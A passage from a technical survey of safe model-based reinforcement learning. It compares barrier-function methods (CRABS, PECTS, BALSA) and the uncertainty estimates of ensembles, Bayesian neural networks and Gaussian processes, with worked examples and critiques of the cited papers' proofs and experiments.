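The form of the function takes care of the first two requirements:

h(x) = 1 − softplus(g(x) − g(x₀)) − B(x).

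Here g is the trainable network, x₀ is the starting state, and softplus(z) = log(1 + eᶻ), which is always positive. The engineer writes B by hand so that it is about 0 at safe states and above 1 at unsafe ones. At the starting state the softplus is 0.69, so h is about 0.31 regardless of g's weights. At an unsafe state 1 − B is negative and the softplus lowers h further, so training can never produce a barrier that classifies an unsafe state as safe.

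Luo and Ma's formula for B has a small gap. When the pole's angle exceeds its limit θ_max, B is 100(|θ|/θ_max − 1). They write that this equals 1 at the limit, but it equals 0 there and reaches 1 only when the angle is 1% over the limit. An unsafe state within that 1% band can have a positive h.

Training has to meet the third requirement. Let U(x, u) be the largest value of −h among the five predicted next states, so that U ≤ 0 means all five lie in the certified set, where h ≥ 0. The algorithm searches the set for states where the current policy's action gives a large U, then adjusts the weights of h to lower U there. It keeps 10,000 candidate states and moves them by random steps that favour larger U, a method called Metropolis-adjusted Langevin sampling. Luo and Ma prefer this to plain gradient ascent, which tends to send many candidates to the same state. An extra term in the loss discourages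 h from falling below the previous round's barrier, since a shrinking certified set would leave the agent nowhere to explore. Because U has many local maxima, the search can still miss a state that violates the condition, in which case the certificate is false even for the five networks.

To collect data, the agent draws 100 noisy variations of the current policy's action and takes one that passes the test on U. If none passes, it takes the policy's own action, which the barrier has certified. Luo and Ma call the policy in this role the safeguard policy. In each round, the algorithm trains this same policy for reward and then corrects it at the worst states the search can find.

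The algorithm printed in Luo and Ma's 2021 conference paper and 2022 revision tests whether U ≤ 1, but by their definitions the test should be U ≤ 0. A threshold of 1 would accept next states with h as low as −1, some of which are unsafe. For example, h is −0.8 when B = 1.5 and the softplus is 0.3. The third requirement uses 0, and so does the revision's appendix, which drops actions with U > 0 from policy training because the exploration procedure would reject them anyway. The 1 looks like a leftover from an older notation with h = 1 − L, since h ≥ 0 is then the same as L ≤ 1, and one formula still has L where h belongs.

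Luo and Ma tested CRABS on two systems with two tasks each. The first system is a pendulum that must stay within 1.5 radians of vertical. In Upright, the agent must hold the pendulum vertical, and in Tilt the agent must hold it at 0.41 radians, the largest angle at which it can still balance. The second system is a pole on a cart, and the cart must stay within 0.9 of the centre. Move rewards the agent for taking the cart far from the centre while the pole tilts by no more than 0.2 radians, and Swing rewards large pole angles up to a limit of 1.5 radians. On every task except Upright, the reward pulls the agent towards the boundary.

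CRABS had no violations in four runs per task, while the baselines had up to several hundred unsafe episodes on some tasks. SAC, a standard algorithm whose only safety measure here is a penalty of 30 for each violation, earned more reward than CRABS on Move and Swing. Violations by CRABS were counted only after it had a safe initial policy. Luo and Ma obtained that policy by running SAC for 100,000 steps and taking the first safe snapshot, and on the two cart tasks they also trained the first dynamics model on 500 safe trajectories.

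Luo and Ma also tried replacing the learned barrier with a hand-made function that was positive only on safe states, while keeping the five networks and the test. This variant earned little reward and had many violations. They suspect that the safeguard policy sometimes could not find any action that stayed inside the hand-made set. The heavy cart had the same problem, and adding networks does not solve it. Their experiments do not isolate the effect of the ensemble, because they report no run with a single network.

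Although the systems were small, a run took about 12 hours on one graphics card, except for Swing, which took about 60. In a footnote to the revision, Luo and Ma say they do not aim for end-to-end formal guarantees, because the search for bad states and the networks' uncertainty estimates both lack worst-case guarantees.

### PECTS

CRABS checks one step ahead, while Kaypak and colleagues' PECTS (Probabilistic Ensembles with CBF-constrained Trajectory Sampling, where CBF stands for control barrier function) checks 25 or 40 steps ahead. Its planner generates a batch of candidate action sequences and simulates each with a group of particles that all start at the current state. At every simulated step, the planner picks a network at random for each particle, checks the barrier condition on that network, and samples the particle's next state from the Gaussian the network predicts. It treats a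 sequence as unsafe if any particle fails the check.

With enough particles, this comes close to the worst-network rule. Suppose the first action violates the condition under one of five networks. The chance that none of P particles draws that network is 0.8ᴾ, or 33% for 5 particles and about 1% for 20. Later in the simulation, noise has also spread the particles apart, and each additional one is another chance of a violation. Besides affecting numerical accuracy, adding particles therefore makes the constraint stricter, as a larger scaling factor would.

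The planner repairs a failing sequence by replacing its actions up to the failing step with those from a randomly chosen sequence that is still safe. If all the sequences fail at the same step, it starts again, and after five such attempts it enters a recovery mode. In this mode it ignores the reward and the constraint and looks for the actions that satisfy the barrier condition by the largest margin, or come closest if none satisfy it, with more weight on the next few steps. Kaypak and colleagues saw the planner use this mode early in training but not in the final evaluation.

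The test on a particle uses the slack of its network e,

Γₑ = h(μₑ) − (1 − α) h(x) − L√(tr Σₑ),

where μₑ is the predicted mean and Σₑ the covariance of the predicted noise. The planner requires Γₑ ≥ 0. Kaypak and colleagues' Proposition 3 connects this to the true system. If μₑ is wrong by at most ε₁, and the predicted noise level √(tr Σₑ) is too small by at most ε₂, then

average of h(x') ≥ (1 − α) h(x) + Γₑ − L(ε₁ + ε₂).

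The proposition therefore guarantees the true condition only if the slack is at least L(ε₁ + ε₂). The planner has no value for either error and requires only that the slack be nonnegative. Among the sequences that pass, it picks the one with the highest predicted reward, which often has little slack near an obstacle. The barrier's loss function pushes the slack above a small positive value at states the agent has visited, but Kaypak and colleagues have no way to tell whether that value is large enough to cover the error.

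The proposition holds for any network under which the action satisfies the condition. If the action satisfies it under every network, the bound therefore holds with the smallest error in the ensemble, even if we don't know which network has that error. This is the best argument for testing all the networks instead of their average.

The three simulated vehicles were a unicycle, a car, and a point that the agent accelerates in two dimensions (a double integrator). Each had to follow a circle between two walls and, in a separate task, reach a goal among obstacles. PETS+SC, the baseline with the learned classifier of unsafe states, runs Chua and colleagues' planner and subtracts 1,000 from the return for each predicted unsafe state.

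| Task | PECTS, safe episodes | PETS+SC, safe episodes | PECTS, reward or success | PETS+SC, reward or success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unicycle, circle | 100% | 100% | 1195 | 1275 |
| Unicycle, goal | 100% | 100% | 99.9% | 90.8% |
| Car, circle | 100% | 89.5% | 1154 | 1239 |
| Car, goal | 100% | 100% | 98.0% | 77.4% |
| Double integrator, circle | 100% | 100% | 1107 | 1149 |
| Double integrator, goal | 100% | 100% | 100% | 99.5% |

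PECTS earned 4% to 7% less reward on the circle tasks and reached the goal more often on the others. The safety record of PETS+SC, which has no barrier condition, makes the table weak evidence for the rule itself. The two methods also differ in several ways. Three model-free methods trained for ten times as many episodes, and each still had unsafe episodes on most tasks.

*Reinforcement Learning with Ensemble Model Predictive Safety Certification* (2024) describes a filter that also looks several steps ahead. The filter uses an ensemble to plan several trajectories, each surrounded by a tube that must respect the constraints, and changes the agent's action if necessary. It starts from data that a safe but poor controller has collected. Adding a coarse prior model of the system could reduce the number of violations to zero.

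### Zero violations in 1,000 episodes

Each 100% for PECTS represents 1,000 episodes without a violation, 200 for each of five trained policies. If the episodes were independent and each had a probability p of a violation, the chance of seeing none would be (1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰. This drops below 5% once p exceeds 0.3%, so the 95% upper confidence limit is three unsafe episodes in a thousand. A circle episode lasts 1,000 steps of 0.02 seconds, so the 1,000 episodes total 5.6 hours of driving. A vehicle that hits a wall every two hours on average would have about a 6% chance of passing this test.

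The episodes were not independent, because all five policies were tested on the same 200. Counting only those 200, the limit rises to 1.5%. For the training procedure, the sample is only five policies. If 45% of training runs produced an unsafe policy, five runs in a row would still all produce safe ones about one time in twenty. The same calculation for the four CRABS runs on each task gives 53%. The two zeros also measure different things, since CRABS had no violations during training and PECTS had none in tests of the finished policies.

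Kaypak and colleagues also derive a bound on the probability of leaving the safe set within a given number of steps, assuming that the true system meets the barrier condition on average. In a car episode they plot, an earlier bound stayed close to 1, which is too high to be informative. Their bound stayed close to 0 for the next 25 steps (half a second), but the bound for the next 40 or 50 steps rose whenever the car was near a wall. They calculated these bounds from the true distribution of the noise, which an agent would not know.

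### Sampled models that come with a guarantee

The 1/(K + 1) argument assumes that the truth is a typical member of the ensemble. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Vignola, Lee and colleagues, 2026) proves a guarantee without that assumption. Its notion of safety is looser than a barrier condition. Each step of an episode has a cost, and the policy's expected total cost must not exceed a budget d, so a single episode may go over. The principle is otherwise the same, since the method draws M models of the dynamics and allows only policies whose expected cost is at most d − Δ under every model.

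Each model is a whole function drawn at random from a Gaussian process. The proof assumes that the difference between the true dynamics and a known first guess has a norm of at most B in the kernel's function space, where B is known. Roughly, a function has a large norm if its values are large or if it varies faster than the kernel leads one to expect.

Under this assumption, a random draw has some probability p, however small, of lying within a distance ζ of the true dynamics at all inputs at once. For n state variables, p is at least

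exp(−n(B²/2 + φ(ζ))),

where exp(−φ(ζ)) is the probability that a draw from a process centred on zero stays within ζ of zero everywhere. M independent draws all miss with probability at most (1 − p)ᴹ. To keep this below δ, it is enough to draw

M ≥ log δ / log(1 − p)

models. The result comes from *Finite-Sample-Based Reachability for Safe Control with Gaussian Process Dynamics* (2025), which contrasts it with scenario-based methods. Those require the samples and the truth to follow the same distribution, much like the exchangeability behind the one in six. Here the truth is a fixed function that only has to lie in the kernel's function space.

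The margin Δ covers the remaining distance ζ. Random noise helps here, because two models whose predictions differ by much less than the noise produce almost the same distribution of next states. For Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ, an episode of T steps and a cost of at most C per step, Vignola and colleagues get

Δ = ζ √n T² C / σ.

A policy that meets the tightened budget under all M models also meets it under the close model, so its true expected cost is at most d. The guarantee holds for all training episodes at once with probability at least 1 − 2δ. It also requires a starting policy that is safe for every model consistent with the first guess and B.

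The required number of models can be enormous. With B = 2, δ = 5% and a ζ large enough that one draw in 20 stays within ζ of zero, one state variable requires 442 models and four require about 1.43 billion. In practice ζ has to be tiny. With T = 100, C = 1, n = 4 and σ = 0.01, Δ is two million times ζ, so keeping Δ down to 10 requires a ζ of 0.000005.

Vignola and colleagues concede that the bound can be large but report that far fewer models suffice in practice. They used 30 on a simulated pendulum and cart-pole, chosen to match the amount of computation an earlier method used. To save time, they also sampled each transition separately in their main experiments instead of sampling whole functions, and the theorem does not cover this shortcut. The method stayed within the budget in every episode, while a version that applied the constraint only to the Gaussian process's mean violated the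 constraint on both tasks.

For larger problems they replace the draws with five trained networks, and they state that the theorems do not cover this version, because nothing guarantees that at least one of the five is close to the truth. They tested it on a remote-controlled race car that made 60 control decisions a second and had to reach a goal behind a barrier of tyres. The networks first trained on 25,000 recorded transitions from a safe policy, and then the car learned for 75 episodes with each of three random seeds. The cost was the kinetic energy lost in collisions, with a budget that allowed light contact. The car stayed within the budget when the constraint applied to each network separately, and had higher costs when the constraint applied only to the average of the five cost estimates.

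Unlike the experiments with CRABS and PECTS, this comparison isolates the effect of testing every network. It used only three seeds, but the same comparison on five simulated tasks, with 25 runs each, also favoured testing every network. Vignola and colleagues also varied the size of the ensemble on a simulated cart-pole. Five networks were enough to stay within the cost budget, and larger ensembles kept the cost further below it but slightly reduced the reward.

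## Margins from Bayesian neural networks

Vignola and colleagues could prove a result about models drawn from a Gaussian process because they knew that distribution. Unlike an ensemble, a Bayesian neural network also provides a distribution over models, and its posterior spread replaces ensemble disagreement in the margin kσ.

### From prior to predictive distribution

Each setting θ of a network's weights makes the network one particular function, so a distribution over weights is also a distribution over functions. The prior p(θ) expresses what the designer thinks plausible before seeing data. Bayes' rule combines it with the recorded transitions D to give the posterior:

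p(θ | D) = p(D | θ) p(θ) / ∫ p(D | θ') p(θ') dθ'.

The likelihood p(D | θ) is high for weights whose predictions come close to the recorded next states. To predict the outcome y at a new input x, the network averages over all weights in proportion to their posterior probability:

p(y | x, D) = ∫ p(y | x, θ) p(θ | D) dθ.

This average is the predictive distribution. Part of its width is predicted noise, and the rest is the posterior spread.

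Far from the data, the posterior spread stays close to the prior's, so the prior largely determines how big the margin is there. Foong, Burt and colleagues (2019) point out in *On the Expressiveness of Approximate Inference in Bayesian Neural Networks* that a common default, an independent normal prior with variance 1 on every weight, is a strange choice. With four hidden layers of 50 units, it gives the output a standard deviation of about 1,000 at the origin, for data scaled to a size of about 1. They shrink the prior variance as the layers get wider, which keeps the network's outputs at a sensible size.

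The integral in the denominator is the obstacle to exact computation. It runs over every weight, and a modest network with four hidden layers of 256 units has about 200,000. If the output were linear in the weights and all the distributions were Gaussian, the integral would have a simple formula, but the hidden layers make the output nonlinear. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC) avoids the integral by moving through weight space so that, given enough time, it visits weights in proportion to their posterior probability. Researchers treat it as the reference method, but Foong and colleagues could not ensure that it converged for networks with more than two hidden layers of 50 units. Control engineers use approximations that take less computation.

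### What the approximations compute and what they lose

**Monte Carlo dropout** switches off each unit at random with probability p, in training and again when predicting. The controller runs the network perhaps 20 or 50 times on the same input and takes the standard deviation of the outputs. Training costs about the same as for an ordinary network, and a graphics card can process the passes together. The weakness is easiest to see in the output layer. If unit i has activation φᵢ and weight wᵢ, dropping units at random gives the output a variance of

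p(1 − p) Σ wᵢ²φᵢ².

This formula does not include the number of recorded transitions. More data can change the spread only by changing the weights or the activations, so a state that the agent has visited a thousand times can still have a wide margin.

**Mean-field variational inference** gives every weight its own independent normal distribution. Training adjusts the means and variances to minimize the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the product of these distributions and the posterior. The method needs two numbers for each weight, and a prediction again takes many passes, each with newly sampled weights. It discards the correlations between weights, and with them much of the information about where the data lie.

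In a model with two weights, let the output be θ₁x₁ + θ₂x₂, with a prior variance of 1 for each weight and x₁ equal to x₂ in all the recorded data. The data then constrain the sum of the weights but not their difference. Suppose they reduce the output variance for a unit-length input along the data from 1 to 1/99. For a unit-length input perpendicular to the data, the exact variance remains 1. The best mean-field approximation has a variance of 1/50 in both directions, so its standard deviation is about 1.4 times too large where the agent has been and about seven times too small where it hasn't.

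*Gaussian Mean Field Variational Inference can Overestimate Predictive Variance* (Odgers, Riegler and colleagues, 2026) proves the general version for Bayesian linear regression. The mean-field variance is at least as large as the exact one when averaged over inputs distributed like the training data, and at most as large when averaged over inputs that point equally in all directions. The problem gets worse with more weights. With 1,024 weights and data along a single line, the mean-field prediction on the data was nearly indistinguishable from the prior.

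Multiplying the variance by a constant "temperature", which is the same as changing k, could not correct both errors. On several regression benchmarks, the temperature that best matched the exact prediction was below 1 for familiar inputs and higher, often above 1, for unfamiliar ones. The evidence for real neural networks is more limited. Odgers and colleagues trained two networks on the same sine curve, and the one with 512 units per layer had much wider intervals over the observed region than the one with 16.

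**The Laplace approximation** fits a Gaussian around the weights of an ordinary trained network. The covariance is the inverse of the curvature of the loss, so weights that the data determine closely get a small variance. Unlike the mean-field method, it can keep correlations between weights, but a full covariance matrix for 200,000 weights has 40 billion entries, so practical versions store only parts of it. In the linearised version, the controller runs the network once, computes how each output changes with each weight, and combines these derivatives with the covariance to get the output variance. Drawing weights from the Gaussian and running the original network works worse. *Calibrating your confidence requires thinking of all the ways* (2026), a doctoral thesis, attributes this known underfitting to the Gaussian not being aligned with the curved sets of weights that give the same function.

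**Last-layer methods** treat only the weights of the last layer as uncertain. The earlier layers turn the input x into p features φ(x), and the variance of each output is φᵀSφ, where S is the covariance of the last layer's weights. Computing this variance takes one pass through the network and a small matrix product, which is about 16,000 multiplications per output for 128 features. *Gibbs Variational Last Layers for Long-Horizon Dynamics Learning* (Brunzema, Hose and Trimpe, 2026) describes the computation required as close to that of a standard network.

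The drawback is that this approach treats the features as certain. If the earlier layers map a new state to the same features as a familiar one, the spread will be the same for both, however different the states are. With units that output zero for negative inputs, all features can even be zero in some region, and the last layer's weights then contribute no spread. Brunzema and colleagues address a different weakness. Training usually scores one-step predictions, but a planner feeds each prediction back into the model, which compounds the errors. Training on whole segments of trajectories, with a score that penalises large errors less steeply, improved long-horizon predictions across 18 simulated systems. This matters much more for a planner like that of Kaypak and colleagues, which looks up to 40 steps ahead, than for a filter that checks only one step.

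### Two clusters of data and the gap between them

Suppose a car has driving data at low and high speeds but none at medium speeds. A useful margin should widen at medium speeds. Foong and colleagues proved that neither dropout nor the mean-field method can in general produce this widening in networks with one hidden layer whose units output max(0, a).

For dropout, with the inputs themselves never dropped, the variance is a convex function of the input. Its value anywhere on a line between two points is therefore at most the larger of the values at the ends. The proof takes a few lines. Given the first layer, the output is a sum of terms wᵢψ(aᵢ(x)), where aᵢ is a linear function of the input plus a constant and ψ(a) = max(0, a). The output weights are independent, so their variances add:

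variance = Σ Var(wᵢ) ψ(aᵢ(x))² + a constant.

Each term is zero up to some point and then rises as a parabola, so each term is convex, and so is their sum. The variance under the exact posterior need not be convex, because the output weights are correlated. Negative covariances can cancel the variance at the two clusters and leave it high between them.

The mean-field method also makes the first layer random, and its theorem is weaker. If the line between points p and q passes through the origin, the variance at any point on it that is closer to the origin than both p and q is at most the sum of the variances at p and q. Engineers usually centre their data, so the gap between two clusters often contains the origin. If the posterior spread of the drift is 0.0005 at both clusters, the spread in the gap can't exceed 0.0007 with the mean-field method or 0.0005 with dropout. At k = 3 the margin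 there is at most 0.0021 with the mean-field method and 0.0015 with dropout, however wrong the model is. A better optimiser or prior would not raise these limits.

An experiment on two clusters of data in the plane confirmed that the limitation comes from the approximation. HMC closely matched a Gaussian process equivalent to an infinitely wide version of the network, and both were much less certain between the clusters than near them. Dropout and the mean-field method were as confident between the clusters as at the data.

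With two hidden layers, both methods can in theory approximate any continuous mean and any continuous non-negative variance as closely as one likes, but training doesn't find those solutions. Both methods were still often about ten times overconfident between the clusters, and somewhat underconfident at them, in networks with more than one hidden layer. Even when Foong and colleagues started mean-field training from weights that already gave the right variance, optimising the usual objective removed it.

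They also tested the models on choosing which data to collect, a task that depends on the spread. Each model started with five of 11,934 measurements in 14 dimensions and added 50 more, one at a time, always choosing the one it was least certain about. The Gaussian process ended with a test error of 0.04, against 0.12 when the points were picked at random. A mean-field network with one hidden layer ended at 0.94, against 0.15 for random picks. A model that always predicts zero would have an error near 1. With four hidden layers, the two methods performed about equally, at 0.31 and 0.32. An agent that explores or avoids regions where its model is uncertain relies on the same uncertainty estimates.

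*Understanding Approximation for Bayesian Inference in Neural Networks* (2022) responds to these results without disputing the proofs. A mean-field network with three hidden layers of 100 units showed significantly raised uncertainty in the gap, though less than HMC, while a single-layer network showed little. Deep networks therefore tend to fail in the gap but do not always, which is of little help to a designer who cannot run HMC to check. *Understanding the Trade-offs in Accuracy and Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) goes further, questioning the belief that mean-field approximations are too restrictive. HMC improved only the accuracy of its single-layer networks, and became a burden even for slightly deeper ones. But performance averaged over a test set can hide poor uncertainty estimates in the gap. *'In-Between' Uncertainty in Bayesian Neural Networks* (2019) found that the standard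 splits of common regression benchmarks do not test for this problem, and that the linearised Laplace approximation does far better in the gap than the mean-field method but scales less well.

### BALSA

BALSA, the best-known barrier method built on Bayesian networks, treats the spread as if it were random shaking of the vehicle, instead of subtracting kσ. Fan, Nguyen and colleagues presented it in *Bayesian Learning-Based Adaptive Control for Safety Critical Systems* (2019) with fast Mars rovers in mind, which must adapt to unfamiliar ground without waiting for instructions from Earth.

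The vehicle has position x₁ and velocity x₂, and its acceleration is f(x) + g(x)u plus noise, where u is the action. Fan and colleagues assume that g is known and invertible, but they have only a rough model f̂ of f. The controller picks a desired acceleration μ and applies u = g⁻¹(μ − f̂). The actual acceleration is then μ + Δ(x) plus noise, where Δ = f − f̂ is the error of the rough model.

A path planner supplies a reference trajectory, and e is the difference between the vehicle's state and the reference. The controller builds μ from four parts: the reference acceleration, a feedback term that pulls the vehicle back to the path, a safety correction μ_qp, and minus a learned estimate m(x) of Δ. Substituting these gives the tracking-error dynamics

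de = (Ae + G(μ_qp + Δ − m)) dt + GΣ dξ.

The matrix A contains the feedback, G feeds accelerations into the velocity part of the state, Σ is the size of the real noise, and ξ is a Wiener process. A Wiener process is a random path whose changes over separate intervals are independent and have variance equal to the interval's length. If m equals Δ, the model error disappears.

A Bayesian model learns m and a spread σ from recorded accelerations. Fan and colleagues then set Δ − m to zero and replace Σ with σ, which gives de = (Ae + Gμ_qp) dt + Gσ dξ. They state that this is valid as long as σ accurately captures both the missing data and the noise.

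Safety comes from a reciprocal barrier B, a function such as 1/h that goes to infinity at the boundary of the safe set. Over a short time dt, noise moves the state by a random amount δ whose average square is σ²dt. Since B(x + δ) ≈ B + B'δ + ½B''δ², noise raises the average of B at the rate ½σ²B'', even though it pushes equally in both directions. With several variables, this rate becomes the second-order term in the barrier condition:

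(∂B/∂x)ᵀ(A₀x + G(μ_d + μ_qp)) + ½ tr(GσσᵀGᵀ ∂²B/∂x²) ≤ γ₃(h(x)).

Here A₀x moves the position at the current velocity, μ_d is the acceleration already planned, and γ₃ is an increasing function that is zero at zero. The condition is linear in μ_qp, so a quadratic program can enforce it. As printed, μ_d still contains −m(x), which the true Δ has already cancelled in the equation above, so the predicted acceleration would be wrong by m(x).

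By the theorem, a system that starts in the safe set and always meets the condition stays in the set with probability 1. Roughly, the average of B stays finite because it can rise only at a limited rate, whereas any chance of touching the boundary, where B is infinite, would make the average infinite. Because each model update changes σ, Fan and colleagues extend an earlier theorem by Clark to this case by induction over the intervals between updates.

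*Almost-Sure Safety Guarantees of Stochastic Zero-Control Barrier Functions Do Not Hold* (So, Clark and Fan, 2023) showed that the proof technique behind that theorem fails for barriers that use h directly. For example, pure Brownian motion with h = x meets the corresponding condition without any control, yet soon becomes negative. The paper gave a new proof for reciprocal barriers, so BALSA's theorem still holds. It also showed that the theorem requires the push away from the boundary, divided by σ², to grow at least about as fast as 1/h near the boundary, which no motor can supply. BALSA's quadratic program includes limits on the action and a slack variable for the barrier, and the guarantee no longer holds when the slack is positive.

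### Why a constant error is not noise

The remaining error Δ − m is not random from one moment to the next. If the model underestimates the slope of a hill, it does so for as long as the vehicle is on that hill. Writing ε for this error, the left side of the true condition contains the additional term

(∂B/∂x)ᵀGε,

which is linear in ε and depends on the gradient of B. The term meant to cover it is quadratic in σ and depends on the curvature. Nothing makes one as large as the other.

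At the wall, the step lasted 0.1 seconds, so the five networks' numbers become a mean drift of 0.11 per second, a spread of 0.014 and a true drift of 0.13. With B = 1/h and the choice γ₃(h) = γ/h that Fan and colleagues use in their experiments, the condition reduces to

u ≤ γh − 0.11 − σ²/h.

With γ = 2, which corresponds to α = 0.2, the limit at h = 0.1 is 0.088, but under the true drift it should be only 0.070. The margin σ²/h is 0.002, a tenth of the error it has to cover, whereas a margin of 2σ would be 0.028.

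The margin grows as the point approaches the wall, and at h = 0.01 it matches the error. The point comes to rest about 0.006 from the wall, so the reciprocal barrier makes the method work in this case. But if the spread is ten times too small, as Foong and colleagues often found between clusters, the margin is a hundred times smaller. With steps of 0.1 seconds, the point then passes the wall on the eleventh step, as it did with no margin. A margin of 2σ would shrink only tenfold, but would still be too small here. If the condition used h = 1 − x directly, the second derivative would be zero and the spread would add no margin, whatever its size.

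The spread of a drift can't be used directly as the diffusion coefficient in a stochastic differential equation, because the spread is a speed and the coefficient is a distance per square root of time. Substituting one for the other makes the margin depend on the unit of time. With time measured in minutes instead of seconds, the same spread would give a margin 60 times as large, and the filter would drive the point backwards.

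*On the Problem of Reformulating Systems with Uncertain Dynamics* (Lew, Sharma and colleagues, 2021) lists BALSA among several methods with this flaw. Its simplest example is a point that moves at a constant unknown speed θ, drawn once from a normal distribution with variance 1. After time t, the point's position has variance t². Replacing θ with white noise gives a variance of t, so after 100 seconds the standard deviation is 10 instead of 100. In a second example, a feedback controller stabilises the white-noise version, but the original system is unstable whenever θ is more than one standard deviation above its mean, which happens 16% of the time.

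They allow that the white-noise version might sometimes be more conservative, and conjecture that this holds over long horizons for some standard controllers. Fan and colleagues cite an earlier version of the critique and call their approximation reasonable in practice until better methods exist. They also say that their results extend easily if a bound on ε is known. Such a bound would enter through the gradient, as the margin L·e does.

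### The vehicle tests

In Fan and colleagues' first simulation, a car had to follow a path with obstacles on it while a disturbance slowed the car and pulled it to the right. The disturbance was a fixed function of speed and heading, with no randomness, so the spread was modeling an error that is not diffusion. BALSA, using a dropout network, avoided the obstacles and tracked the path well. Controllers without a barrier, and one with a barrier but no learning, violated the constraints. A controller with a fixed error bound stayed safe but tracked poorly. No version used the learned mean without the spread, so the test doesn't show what the second-order term contributed.

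A second simulation compared three Bayesian models by average tracking error in position:

| Time | No learning | Gaussian process | Dropout | ALPaCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First minute | 0.580 | 0.399 | 0.408 | 0.390 |
| Second minute | 0.522 | 0.097 | 0.105 | 0.110 |

ALPaCA is a last-layer method that adapts to recent data. The Gaussian process became too slow beyond 500 data points. The three methods track almost equally well, but tracking depends mainly on the mean m, and the table doesn't measure whether σ was right.

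Learning reduced the mean tracking error of a one-fifth-scale car from 1.417 to 0.799 and the largest error from 6.003 to 2.310 as the car drove figure-eights at 2 metres per second over sand and rocks. In a separate run, Fan and colleagues placed an obstacle in the car's path, and the car slowed down and avoided a collision even though its position estimate was drifting. They do not report the number of trials.

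### Few successors

Barrier methods rarely use Bayesian neural networks. *Model-Assisted Probabilistic Safe Adaptive Control With Meta-Bayesian Learning* (2023) adds a Bayesian output layer to a network pre-trained on similar tasks, then refines that layer with a few samples from the new task. Other work described as Bayesian relies on ensembles. *Safe Exploration Using Bayesian World Models and Log-Barrier Optimization* (2024) approximates its posterior with an ensemble. It assumes that the true model is in the set of models it considers, and acknowledges that this is hard to verify.

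Bayesian neural networks appear more often in methods that verify a whole policy. *Probabilistic Reach-Avoid for Bayesian Neural Networks* (Wicker, Laurenti and colleagues, 2023) computes a lower bound on the probability that a system reaches its target without entering an unsafe state, then searches for policies that raise the bound. This probability is calculated under the learned network, so the bound would be too optimistic if the posterior were too narrow between clusters of training data.

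*Bayesian Safety Guarantees for Port-Hamiltonian Systems with Learned Energy Functions* (2025) requires the barrier condition to hold for every model in a credible set, which contains the true dynamics with a stated posterior probability. This avoids the diffusion shortcut, so model error can persist indefinitely without invalidating the guarantee. However, the set comes from a Gaussian process, not a neural network.

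## Why Gaussian process bounds do not carry over to neural networks

That credible set comes from a Gaussian process because a theorem relates the process's standard deviation σ to its error. Under certain premises, the theorem gives a factor k such that, with a stated probability, the interval μ ± kσ around the mean μ contains the true function at all inputs at once. A barrier filter with a margin based on this uniform error bound inherits its probability. Ensembles and Bayesian neural networks also output a μ and a σ, which designers put into the same formula, but the theorem does not cover these models.

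### The bound

Chowdhury and Gopalan (2017), in *On Kernelized Multi-armed Bandits*, proved the bound for a different problem, in which an algorithm searches for the best of infinitely many options by trying them and observing noisy rewards. Let f be an unknown function, such as the drift in the wall example, and let an agent measure it n times. With probability at least 1 − δ, for all inputs x and all n,

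|f(x) − μₙ(x)| ≤ (B + R√(2(γₙ + 1 + ln(1/δ)))) σₙ(x).

Here μₙ and σₙ are the mean and standard deviation of the Gaussian process after n measurements:

μₙ(x) = κₙ(x)ᵀ(K + λI)⁻¹y,

σₙ(x)² = κ(x, x) − κₙ(x)ᵀ(K + λI)⁻¹κₙ(x).

In these formulas, κ is the kernel, K is the matrix of kernel values between all pairs of measured inputs, κₙ(x) is the vector of kernel values between x and each measured input, and y is the vector of measurements. Chowdhury and Gopalan assume that κ(x, x) is at most 1 and set λ slightly above 1. σₙ depends on where the agent measured but not on the values it measured, because y does not appear in the second formula.

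The expression in the outer brackets is the scaling factor k. B is an upper limit on the norm of f in the kernel's function space, as in Vignola and colleagues' proof. The noise must average zero whatever happened before and have tails no heavier than those of a normal distribution with standard deviation R. γₙ is the maximum information gain, the most that n measurements could reveal about f. For the common squared-exponential kernel, it grows only like (ln n)ᵈ⁺¹ for inputs with d components. δ is the probability that the bound fails at any input after any number of measurements.

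With B = 2, R = 0.5, γₙ = 10 and δ = 0.05, k is 4.65. Reducing δ to 0.0001 raises k only to 5.2. An earlier factor by Srinivas and colleagues, √(2B² + 300γₙ ln³(n/δ)), is about 1,150 for the same B and γₙ, with δ = 0.05 and n = 100.

A safety filter needs the bound to hold for all inputs because it checks a new state at every step and often chooses among many actions. The bound also has to hold for all n, because the agent decides where to measure next based on earlier measurements. The function f is fixed, and the probability concerns only the noise. Chowdhury and Gopalan use a Gaussian process only to compute μₙ and σₙ, and do not assume that f was drawn from one.

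### Why the bound holds

The proof is shortest when the measurements have no noise and λ = 0. In that case, μ has the smallest norm of all functions in the kernel's function space that pass through the measurements. The difference f − μ is therefore zero at every measured input, and its norm is at most that of f, which is at most B. σ(x) is the largest value at x of any function in this space that has norm at most 1 and is zero at every measured input. Scaling by B gives |f(x) − μ(x)| ≤ Bσ(x).

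Noise adds a second error, because μ is then fitted to inaccurate measurements. Chowdhury and Gopalan show that this error is at most σₙ(x) times a single random number, which measures the accumulated noise and does not depend on x. With probability 1 − δ, that number stays below the R term of the formula for all n, so the bound on this error holds at every input simultaneously.

At the wall, suppose the agent has one exact measurement of the drift, 0.0112 at x = 0.8. The kernel is exp(−(x − x')²/(2ℓ²)) with length-scale ℓ = 0.5, and B is 0.02. At x = 0.9, μ is 0.011 and σ is 0.198, so the error in μ is at most Bσ = 0.0040 and the filter permits actions up to u = 0.050. Assuming ℓ = 5 with the same B gives σ = 0.02 and a margin of 0.0004, and the filter then permits actions up to u = 0.084. If the true drift at 0.9 is 0.013, the margin of 0.0040 covers the error, but the margin of 0.0004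 falls short by 0.0014.

The theorem still holds, but the assumption that B = 0.02 was false. Under the kernel with ℓ = 5, any function that takes both of these drift values has a norm of at least 0.09. This was not apparent from the single measurement.

### Two barrier filters

Cheng and colleagues state that a filter with their margin keeps the system in the safe set with probability 1 − δ. But they take k from the normal distribution (2 for 95% confidence), which covers only a single state at a single step. A guarantee for a whole run requires the interval to hold at every state the system visits. Using the uniform factor for k would repair the proof but widen the margin.

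In one simulation, two standard learning algorithms had to keep a pendulum within 1 radian of upright. The pendulum never left that range during learning with the filter, but both algorithms violated the limit severely without it. In a second simulation, the agent controlled the fourth of five cars on a straight road, and the filter kept a distance of 2 metres between cars. There were no violations with the filter, while almost all trials without it had collisions.

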